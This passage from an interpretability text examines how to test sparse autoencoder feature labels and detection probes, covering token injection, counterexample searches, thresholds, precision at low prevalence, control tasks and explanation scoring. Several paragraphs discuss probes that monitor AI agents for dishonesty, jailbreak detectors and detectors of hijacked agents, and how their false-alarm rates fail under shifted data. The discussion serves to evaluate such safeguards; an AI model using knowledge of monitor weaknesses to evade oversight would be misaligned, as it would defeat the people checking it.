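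### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues tested for spurious correlation by token injection. For each candidate feature, they found the tokens on which it had the highest average activation in reasoning text and inserted three of them into ordinary passages of 64 tokens. Some versions put the tokens at the start, while others spread them through the passage or used them to replace random words. Others inserted pairs or triples of adjacent tokens, or tokens together with the words that usually preceded them.

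The equivalent test for a "watermelon" feature would insert "seeds", "slice" and "rind" into a news item about a bank. The passage would still not be about watermelon, so the feature should not activate. Inserting the word "watermelon" would be a poor test, because the passage would then mention the fruit. The method suits reasoning because adding three words to a passage doesn't turn it into reasoning.

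They compared 500 passages with inserted tokens against 500 without, and classified each feature by whichever of eight versions had the largest effect. They called a feature "token-driven" if d was at least 0.8, "partially" token-driven if it was 0.5 to 0.8, "weakly" token-driven if it was 0.2 to 0.5, and "context-dependent" otherwise.

In each of the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates were in one of the three token-driven groups. The paper gives this range for all 22 of its configurations, but including the extra models and ranking methods in its appendices widens it to between 43% and 96%. Of the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations, 44% showed a large effect, 12% a medium effect, 18% a small effect and 26% none.

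The small effects are unlikely to be due to chance, even though each feature had eight opportunities to show one. With 500 passages in each group, a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero. But a small effect is weak evidence that a feature is only a phrase detector. If activations follow a bell curve, the two sets overlap by 92% at a d of 0.2. The large effects are the strongest evidence, and how often they occurred varied widely between models. Only 4% of the candidates from the two Gemma 2 models showed one.

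The mean activation can also overstate the effect of injection on most features. In one Gemma 3 configuration, inserting tokens raised the mean from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. The median, which a few very active features can't dominate, rose from 26 to 69, well below the 144 on real reasoning. Of the main configurations, this one had the fewest token-driven features, so the gap may be smaller in others.

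### Searching for counterexamples with a language model

A feature that doesn't respond to three inserted tokens may still detect a longer phrase or a style of writing. Ma and colleagues therefore had Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples for up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration, for a total of 248 across the main configurations.

Gemini received the feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages that strongly activated the feature, with the activation at each token. It proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detected. It then wrote five passages that fitted the hypothesis without involving reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating passages, which were supposed to keep the reasoning but change the wording. The researchers ran these passages through the original model to measure the feature's activation.

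The thresholds depended on the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages. If that was 100, a passage without reasoning counted as a false positive when it activated the feature above 50, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative when it activated the feature below 5. These strict thresholds kept the search from rejecting features over slight differences in activation. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the feature.

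It classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, and it was highly confident in 236 of those rejections. Tests in the appendices on another 126 features, covering three more models and two other ways of ranking candidates, found no genuine ones either.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature was active on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". Its activation was about 677 both on passages that planned how to solve a sum and on a passage about wiping a table. It did not activate on a paraphrase that correctly added two marbles to seven but started differently. Another feature activated on words such as "separately" and "individually", including in a passage about packing china. Neither feature would be a good basis for monitoring whether a model is reasoning.

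Searches like this are too slow to run on every feature in a dictionary. Ma and colleagues report that each configuration took about two hours of computing, or roughly six minutes per feature in configurations with 20 features. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 68 days on one processor. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, estimates that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model costs $1,300, less than a tenth of a cent each. It makes sense to label every feature cheaply, then search for counterexamples only to the labels that someone plans to rely on.

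### Why sparse training may favour cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect phrase detectors. They model the internal state during reasoning as

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The other term represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and how they divide a problem into steps. Its total strength is about b, spread at random over n other directions, so the typical strength in each direction is b/√n.

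An SAE with a sparsity penalty has to balance accuracy against the sum of its activations. Suppose it already has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for the cue and one for each of the n directions. It then chooses activations z to minimise

(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the activations)

The best solution moves every activation towards zero by λ/2 and sets any activation smaller than λ/2 to exactly zero, so small contributions disappear, however many there are.

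For example, let a and b both equal 1 and let λ be 0.4, so the cutoff is 0.2. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8, which keeps 64% of its squared strength. If the variable part covers 4 directions, each has a typical strength of 0.5, and about half of the total squared strength survives. If it covers 100 directions, each has a typical strength of 0.1, and only about 1% survives. In general, the surviving share is at most

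√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b).

In the example with 100 directions, u is 2 and the limit is 5%. The paper proves a similar result for TopK SAEs.

This differs from absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a more general one. Here the cue is still represented because it is concentrated in one direction, while the rest of the reasoning is too spread out to be worth representing.

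The argument's weakness is its assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. In the proof's model, pieces of reasoning all share only the cue. If a network also had one direction that was strong whenever it reasoned, whatever the wording, an SAE could represent that direction as easily as the word "wait". The proof therefore shows why an SAE would miss reasoning if the network represents it diffusely, but it doesn't rule out reasoning features. Ma and colleagues themselves present it as motivation for the experiments.

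### Would a good feature have passed?

A search that needs only three failures of each kind may reject any imperfect detector. Ten rounds of five give it up to 50 attempts at each kind. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability that it finds three of each is:

| Share of attempts that fool the feature | Rejected within ten rounds | Rejected within two rounds |
|---|---|---|
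| 2% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 79% | 0.5% |
| 20% | over 99% | 10% |
| 40% | over 99% | 69% |
| 50% | over 99% | 89% |

A feature that was correct on 90% of passages designed to cause errors would be an excellent detector, yet this search would find enough counterexamples to reject it about four times in five. The result "none of 248" is therefore less informative than it sounds.

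How quickly the searches ended is more informative. Ma and colleagues report that 75% of them reached three failures of each kind within two rounds. According to the table, this would be very unlikely if the features were wrong on 10% of attempts. A rate between 40% and 50% fits much better, though this estimate is rough because attempts in one round resemble each other and later rounds build on earlier ones. The paper also gives these counts for 153 features instead of 248, without explaining the difference. Still, the counts make it unlikely that the study rejected many nearly perfect features.

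The study would have been more convincing with a positive control, a case where the right answer is known to be yes. None of the appendices includes one. The researchers could have run the same search on a feature with a well-tested label, such as the Arabic feature from Bricken and colleagues, using a definition that matched the label. If the search had rejected that feature too, its results on reasoning would mean little. Another option is to build a small system in which the correct answers are known in advance. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses a synthetic task of this kind, although it tests a different property, whether a feature is causally necessary.

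#### Were the counterexamples valid?

A false positive is a valid counterexample only if the concept is absent from it, and a false negative only if the concept is present. Ma and colleagues checked the activations on their generated texts but, unlike Tian and colleagues, report no independent check of the content.

Some of the published texts are debatable. In one passage that counted as free of reasoning, someone works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes. In another, a prisoner plans an escape through a ventilation shaft. Both could pass for practical reasoning. Conversely, one "paraphrase" of a plan for discussing AI ethics states only that ethical risks are greatest during data collection. It gives a conclusion without the planning, so it might be correct for a reasoning feature not to activate on it.

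Some of the false negatives are also near duplicates. For one feature, two of the three listed are almost the same paragraph about supporting software in several languages. Three such counterexamples may be evidence of only two distinct failures, or even one.

The paraphrases also have a statistical problem. Gemini rewrote passages that had activated the feature unusually strongly, and almost any rewrite of such a passage will activate it less. The researchers did not compare the drop in activation with the drop from ordinary paraphrases by someone who had no hypothesis about the feature. Doing so would have shown how much of the drop came from removing the suspected phrase.

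#### What the result does and doesn't rule out

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features that researchers select by comparing activations on two kinds of text. A feature might respond both to typical phrases and to some aspect of reasoning, and still fail their definition. Information about reasoning might also be spread over many features, or represented in a nonlinear way that no single feature captures. They say their results don't rule out that SAEs represent something relevant to reasoning.

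The choice of text may narrow the result further. The reasoning passages were truncated to 64 tokens, according to an appendix. Phrases such as "First, I need to" are most common near the start of a long answer, so passages from the middle of a proof might have produced different candidates.

A small steering experiment adds little evidence. Ma and colleagues amplified three of the top features and tested the model on two benchmarks. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but amplifying one feature reduced accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the intervention may simply have disrupted the model's output.

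The evidence is strong enough to reject "reasoning" as an unqualified label for the tested features. Injection shows that many of them respond to a few words, and the clearest counterexamples show that others respond to stock phrases. The evidence does not establish how often each feature would be wrong in use.

### From found failures to failure rates

One counterexample refutes the claim that a feature is active if and only if the concept is present. Few features could meet that standard, and a useful definition rarely needs it. Feature 4,117 was predicted to exceed an activation of 2 on at least 90% of watermelon passages and on fewer than 1% of passages about other melons, watercolours or swimming pools. Whether three failures refute that prediction depends on how many passages were tested and how they were chosen.

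To support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 300 random passages with no failures. One failure in a larger sample would still be compatible with the prediction, whereas 100 failures in 300 would refute it. The rate for each kind of near negative should also be separate, because an average depends on how many passages of each kind the tester happened to include. An invented set of results for 4,117 might be:

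| Passages | Tested | Activation above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Watermelon, random selection | 50 | 49 |
| Watermelon, rewritten without the word | 50 | 22 |
| Other melons, random selection | 300 | 0 |
| Swimming pools, random selection | 300 | 0 |
| Watercolours, random selection | 300 | 117 |
| Written by a language model to fool the feature | 40 | 15 |

The prediction holds for other melons and swimming pools but fails badly for watercolours, at 39%. The result for rewritten passages suggests that the feature depends more on the word "watermelon" than on the fruit. A user could keep the label for text that contains the word and doesn't discuss painting, or drop the label and look for a better feature.

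The last row doesn't estimate an error rate for ordinary text, because the language model chose those passages to make the feature fail. The tester can use it to decide which groups to sample next. If the search had found only watercolour passages, the tester could have collected 300 random watercolour passages and measured how often the feature failed on them. The same step would strengthen the reasoning study. Once Gemini had found a feature that was active on "First, I need to", the researchers could have collected random recipes, diaries and repair guides containing the phrase, and random pieces of reasoning without it, and counted how often the feature was active on each.

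## Building and testing a detection probe

In the invented test results, feature 4,117 was active on 39% of passages about watercolours and inactive on more than half of the passages about watermelons that didn't contain the word. Someone who only wants to find text about watermelons can try to reduce these errors with a detection probe, which can use the model's whole internal state instead of the single number that gives the feature's activation. To build a probe, a researcher labels passages, trains a small classifier to tell them apart, chooses the score at which it flags a passage, and measures its errors on new text.

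### From labelled passages to an alarm

The positives are passages about watermelon. The negatives should include ordinary text and near negatives, such as passages about cantaloupe, because a probe trained only to separate watermelon from tax law may learn to detect food in general. The person labeling the passages should not see the feature's activations.

The researcher then runs every passage through the model and saves the internal state h at one layer. The definition has to name the layer because the probe's weights are meaningful only there. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 datasets and used layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B for most of them, because ordinary probes did best there.

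Most probes compute a linear score:

s = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in the state, and b is a constant. With w = (2, −1) and b = −3, the state (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, and the state (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 3 = −3. Logistic regression, a common way to train such a probe, converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 98% for the first state and 5% for the second. Training adjusts w and b to give the positives high probabilities and the negatives low ones. Another method, which takes less computation, sets w to the average state of the positives minus the average state of the negatives.

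A passage has one state per token, so the probe also needs a rule for combining tokens, called pooling. Suppose a 200-token passage mentions watermelon once, and the score is 10 at that token and −1 everywhere else. The average is about −0.9, so with a threshold of zero, a probe that averages the scores would miss the passage, while one that takes the maximum would catch it. But when a probe takes the maximum, a false alarm at any one token flags the whole passage. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, a 200-token passage would have about a 2% chance. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for concept detection, averages the token scores. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly read only the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole passage. An attention probe learns its own pooling, using one trained vector to weight each token and another to score it.

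Positive examples are often scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and for dishonest answers on as few as one to ten positives. Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of an equal number raised sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best probes. For spam in text messages, however, sensitivity fell by 3 points. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty this way made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned the language model's style.

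#### Fixing the threshold

The researcher needs a separate set of passages for choosing the threshold. A probe separates its training passages better than it will separate new ones, and choosing the threshold on the test passages would inflate the test results. With 1,000 new passages that lack the feature, the researcher can set the threshold so that 20 of them score above it, for a false-alarm rate of 2%.

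As with failure rates, a small set of negatives can't show that the false-alarm rate is low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which tests probes that monitor AI agents, reports that even with a threshold above every negative's score, a 5% limit needs at least 59 negatives and a 10% limit needs 29. A 2% limit would need 149. One of the paper's datasets had only 23 independent negatives, too few even for the 10% limit.

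Even with enough negatives, a threshold can fail if they differ from the text on which the probe will run. In another of the paper's settings, a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% gave a rate of 18.67% on the test data. If the calibration and test data had come from the same distribution, a result that bad would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a threshold that 10% of positions in the Pile exceeded. On other text, the share ranged from 3.8% for answers with many numbers to 12.7% for chat instructions. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises the same concern about detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Researchers often calibrate these detectors on curated harmless prompts, but real users write differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's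 account of its monitoring probes, reports that probes struggle with long inputs and conversations with several turns.

#### Testing on unseen sources

If the positives come from food blogs and the negatives from newspapers, a probe can succeed by telling blogs from newspapers. Splitting the passages at random would not expose this, because the training and test sets would share the flaw. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature active mostly on punctuation separated the two well, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its accent probes. The Welsh recordings all came from a single speaker, and so did the New Zealand ones, so those probes may partly recognise a voice.

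The remedy is to keep some sources entirely out of the training data. For example, researchers could train a watermelon probe on web pages and novels, then test it on news reports and gardening forums after removing any passages that also appear in the training data.

### When the concept is rare

Suppose a watermelon probe has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate, and someone runs it on 1,000,000 passages, of which 1% mention watermelon.

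| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermelon | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| No watermelon | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 28,800 alarms are correct, so precision is about 31%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positives and negatives, is (90% + 98%)/2 = 94%. Ordinary accuracy is 97.9%, but a probe that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

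The general formula, with p for the share of passages that contain the concept, is

precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate).

The same probe would have a precision of 98% on a test set where half the examples are positive. To reach 90% precision when 1% of examples are positive, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low requires testing the probe on about 3,000 random negatives and getting no false alarms.

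Whether 31% is good enough depends on the use. Someone who reads all 28,800 flagged passages will find nine-tenths of the watermelon passages while reading less than 3% of the collection, but a program that deleted every flagged passage would be wrong in more than two-thirds of its deletions.

Many studies report the AUROC but neither precision nor a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision when positives are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was intended to catch 80% of them, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1% of cases, its estimated precision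 was 0.4%.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) states that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate carry over from one collection to another, while precision does not. This is correct only if the mix of negatives stays the same. For example, the watermelon probe might raise false alarms on 11% of passages about other melons and 1% of all other negatives. If other melons make up a tenth of the negatives, the overall false-alarm rate is 2%. In a collection from a fruit growers' website, they might make up half, which would raise the rate to 6%. At the same prevalence, precision would fall to 13%. The study of hijacked agents also found that the mix of negatives mattered as much as how rare the attacks were. Reporting a false-alarm rate for each kind of negative lets users recalculate precision for their own text.

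### Comparison with random examples and random labels

In a 512-dimensional space, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any 513 points, however they are labeled. A perfect score on 400 training passages is therefore no evidence that the model represents watermelon, and the resulting direction w may be meaningless.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) faced this problem with image classifiers. They defined a concept such as "striped" by a set of photos, in some experiments only 30. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's internal states on those photos from its states on random photos, and called the direction w, perpendicular to the boundary, a concept activation vector. For each zebra photo, they then calculated whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The concept's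 score for that class is the share of photos for which it would.

They pointed out that a random set of photos also produces a vector, and therefore a score. To guard against this, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photos as negatives each time. They accepted a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5 after a correction for multiple tests.

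With 500 repetitions, this test can pass very small effects. If the scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would pass easily. Every run also uses the same photos of the concept, so repetition can't reveal a bias in them. When Kim and colleagues sorted photos of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photos. Another useful check for a watermelon probe is to train the same kind of probe many times with random passages as the "positives" and test each one on new passages. If these probes do better than chance, something is wrong with the procedure.

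#### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe had found a property in the model or learned the task itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an earlier language model. A probe might predict that "dog" is a noun because ELMo represents nouns, or because the probe has memorised the usual tag for "dog".

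They therefore built a control task by randomly assigning one of the 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary and using that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising individual words and memorising the tag for each. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
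|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but far better at memorising. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify words there.

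*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task, so a model that only memorises each word's tag is the best possible one for the control task but a poor one for language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. Part of the difficulty is that internal states carry the identity of words, so success on random tags is not entirely due to the probe. Selectivity is safer for comparing probes on the same data than as a threshold that a probe must meet.

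The random labels should also match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a chain of reasoning will help when copied into another run of the model. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. For a watermelon probe, the most likely shortcut is the source of the text. A control could give all text from a website the same random label and measure how well the same kind of probe learns those labels.

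### A named feature or a new probe

Two possible detectors for "watermelon" are feature 4,117 with a threshold on its activation, and a probe trained on labelled passages. The probe uses neither the feature nor the feature's label. Even if feature 4,117 actually detects the letters "water", the probe can still work, as long as a linear score can extract information about the fruit from the layer. The probe's success would therefore not be evidence that the feature's label is correct.

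*AxBench* allows a direct comparison, because its 500 concepts come from the automatic labels of SAE features in a version of Gemma 2 2B. Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, half of them with the concept. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, sets out the average results on the test texts:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The feature from which the label came | 0.755 |
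| Best of about 16,000 features, chosen with the training texts | 0.911 |
| Classifier that sees only which words occur | 0.931 |
| New linear probe | 0.946 |

The gap between 0.755 and 0.911 shows that many labels fitted some other feature better than the one they were written for. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that recognised Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989 but was automatically mislabelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". The word-based classifier's score suggests that much of the benchmark can be solved from vocabulary alone, so these results may not hold for concepts that lack typical words.

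#### Do several features do better?

To give SAEs a better chance, Kantamneni and colleagues also combined features. For each dataset, they picked the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between positives and negatives, and trained a logistic regression on them. To keep the comparison fair, they simulated someone who could choose among several methods. They chose the best ordinary method for each dataset on validation data, then added SAE probes to the choices and checked whether the final test score improved.

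On average it fell slightly. The procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when the researchers reduced the training data, made one class rare or corrupted some of the labels. They often did worse when the text changed. A feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it was inactive on the French phrase.

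One apparent success for SAEs came from comparison with a weak baseline. When SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens and ordinary probes used only the last token, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. Adding an attention probe to the ordinary methods reduced the figure to 8.7%.

Single features had an advantage where labels seemed to be wrong. Many labels appear to be wrong in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature that was active on ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76 against the official labels. But on sentences where a majority of three language models disagreed with the official label, it did better than both the ordinary probe and a probe with 128 features. This is probably because a flexible probe learns some of the errors in its training labels, while a single feature has little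 capacity to do so.

Trained probes were also the better detectors in most other results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt, which is partly why their team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes how SAEs are trained and reports much better detection on unfamiliar data, but probes on the raw internal state still did better. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), an image classifier had an F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and precision) of 0.998, against 0.897 and 0.752 for the best combinations of SAE features. That comparison gives the classifier an advantage, because it had more supervision and was scored on its own training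 data.

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) helps locate the loss. In Boltz-1, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, a new probe detected spirals called helices with an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single SAE feature. For strands, another common structure, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. Yet a probe trained on all the SAE features recovered about 97% of the new probe's performance in the same part of the network. The SAE had kept nearly all the information but spread it over many features, so no single feature was a good detector. Unlike a linear probe, a feature in a TopK SAE can also switch off because other features outrank it, as Huang and colleagues showed with paraphrases.

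Features are still useful because a trained probe can only look for a concept that someone has already named. *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts instead of detecting known ones. A high score doesn't prove that a probe has isolated its concept. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested a linear probe on artificial data whose hidden variables are known. In one test, the probe kept an AUROC of about 0.93 on new combinations of variables, while a measure of how well it had identified those variables fell to 0.07. One direction may also be too few for a concept with many members, such as animals or countries. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) found that steering a model with spaces of several dimensions covered such concepts better than steering with single directions.

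### Chance matches among thousands of features

A feature chosen as the best of 16,384 for a concept may have won by luck, just like a label chosen from many candidates. Suppose someone tests the features on five passages about watermelon and five about other things. A feature with random activations and no ties would rank all five watermelon passages above the others with a probability of 1 in 252. If all 16,384 features were random in this way, about 65 of them would look like perfect watermelon detectors.

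Testing on more passages makes chance matches less likely. With 72 positive and 72 negative passages, as in *AxBench*, a perfect match by chance is practically impossible, but the best of 16,384 random features would still have an AUROC of about 0.69.

The simplest remedy, as with labels, is to test only the winning feature, on passages that the search did not use. A feature that matched by chance will then score about 0.5. The average of 0.911 in *AxBench* was obtained this way, with features chosen on the training texts and scored on the others. Testing ten finalists and reporting the best would again mean selecting a feature on the passages used to score it. Cross-validation, in which each part of the training data takes a turn as the validation set, has a similar problem if someone first chooses the feature using all the data, because the validation passages have then influenced the choice.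 *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by repeating the selection within each training portion.

Testing on held-out data from the same source can catch a probe that did well by chance, but not one that relies on a spurious correlation found throughout that source. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the single feature that best identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency (AUROC 0.782) was active on strings of numbers. The numbers probably differed in some way between the two sets of headlines, so a new random sample would show the same difference. Finding this kind of error requires testing on text from another source or having a person examine what activates the feature.

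#### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Researchers sometimes want to list every feature related to a concept. Testing 32,000 features at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 1,600 false discoveries if none were related. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of listed features that are unrelated to the concept.

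The method gives each feature an artificial twin, called a knockoff. A program generates the twins without looking at the labels, so that they have the same pattern of correlations as the real features but no extra information about the concept. A single classifier then trains on the features and their twins together. For each feature, the statistic is

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its twin|.

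A feature that adds no information about the concept is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it. The number of features with strongly negative W therefore estimates how many of those with strongly positive W are there by luck. For a target rate of 10%, the method uses the smallest threshold t at which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar applied this to film reviews labelled positive or negative, using Pythia-70M, a small language model. The study kept the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768 at one layer. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

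Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry real information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail if the sample was too small to detect its contribution or if another feature carries the same information. The guarantee limits the average share of false selections over many repetitions to 10%, so more than 10% of these particular 129 could be false. It also depends on the twins being realistic, but the program drew them from a bell-curve model, which fits SAE activations poorly because the activations are never negative and often exactly zero. Keeping only the most active features may also have excluded rare but precise ones.

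Even a perfect list would show only that its features are associated with sentiment in these reviews, not why. A researcher would still have to test a label for each feature. For defining a single feature, testing on held-out passages from a new source is simpler and more informative. The knockoff method is more useful for reporting dozens of features at once.

### What a successful probe establishes

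Harding connects probes to the first of the three conditions for representation, that the pattern of activity carries information about the property. The probe's average error on new inputs sets a lower limit on that information. If half the passages are about watermelon, whether a given passage is about watermelon is one bit of information. A probe with an average logarithmic loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the internal state carries at least 0.8 bits of that information. A failed probe is much weaker evidence, because the information might be present in a form that a linear score can't capture.

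A model may not use the information a probe can decode. As Harding notes, internal states are close to complete records of the input, so a researcher can recover many properties from them that may play no part in the task. Suppose a model has to judge whether sentences are grammatical. A probe might distinguish sentences about watermelons from sentences about cantaloupes almost perfectly, even though that difference would not affect the model's judgment. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to remove it while changing the rest of the state as little as possible, then check whether the model performs worse.

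Harding also explains why control tasks matter. Nobody can directly observe how the later layers use a state, so the probe stands in for them. If those layers are unlikely to work by memorising arbitrary labels, a probe that can do so is a poor stand-in. A selective probe is a better one, but it may still use the state differently from the later layers.

A watermelon probe with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate would show that the named layer carries usable information about the fruit in text like the test passages. That is enough for a search tool or content filter. A claim that the model relies on the concept needs more evidence, because probes are poor predictors of what happens when researchers intervene on the model. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared the effects implied by linear probes with estimates computed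 from the models. In four pairs of models and SAEs, the probes typically overstated a feature's effect by a factor of tens to hundreds. When the researchers switched off single features and the output changed, the probes had predicted the direction of the change in only 17% to 35% of cases.

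## Whether the words of a label carry information

A successful probe is no evidence for a feature's label. The usual evidence is an explanation score, which measures how well someone who reads the label can predict the feature's activity. If the label "watermelon" is informative, a reader should predict the activity of feature 4,117 well with the label and much worse without it. Most scoring methods measure only the predictions made with the label.

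### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). A language model, the scorer, reads the label and a passage, then predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, calculated over all the tokens of all the passages together. An invented five-word passage for feature 4,117 might give:

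| | sliced | the | watermelon | rind | thinly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "watermelon" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The real activations have a mean of 2 and the predictions a mean of 3. Multiplying each token's two deviations from these means and adding the results gives 50. The squared deviations add up to 48 and 80, so the correlation is 50/√(48 × 80) = 0.81. Predicting a response to "rind" and missing the one to "sliced" both lower the score. Getting the scale wrong doesn't affect it, because doubling every prediction or adding 1 to all of them leaves a correlation unchanged.

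Simulation is slow, so EleutherAI described two methods that take less compute in 2024. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* later applied them on a large scale.

In detection, the scorer reads the label and a few whole passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 active passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random inactive ones. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on the active passages and its accuracy on the inactive ones.

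In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. This can catch a label that has the right topic but the wrong cause. Suppose feature 4,117 had the label "summer picnics". Many of the passages that activate it might describe picnics, so the label could do well in detection. In fuzzing, the marked word would be "watermelon", and the scorer could answer that it doesn't fit the label.

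Simulation needed about 24,000 prompt tokens for five examples, while each of the other methods needed fewer than 800. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. EleutherAI treats this as a sanity check, since simulation is not ground truth either. Manual inspection also showed that scorers were very bad at recognising passages with marks on the wrong tokens.

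### High scores without the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how well simple rules can do on these tests without using the label or the text. Most of the data were fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for features of GPT-2 small. Each stored test has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't.

The program that prepares the tests marks every token in an active passage whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. An inactive passage has no such tokens, so the program marks random ones. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the 30% threshold leaves unmarked in active passages. Inactive passages therefore end up with more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9.

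Suppose a watermelon passage has activations of 8, 2 and 1. Only the 8 is above the threshold of 2.4, so the passage gets one mark. If active passages have three active tokens on average, every inactive passage gets three marks. Someone can then answer "no" to passages with three marks and "yes" to the rest, without knowing that the feature relates to fruit.

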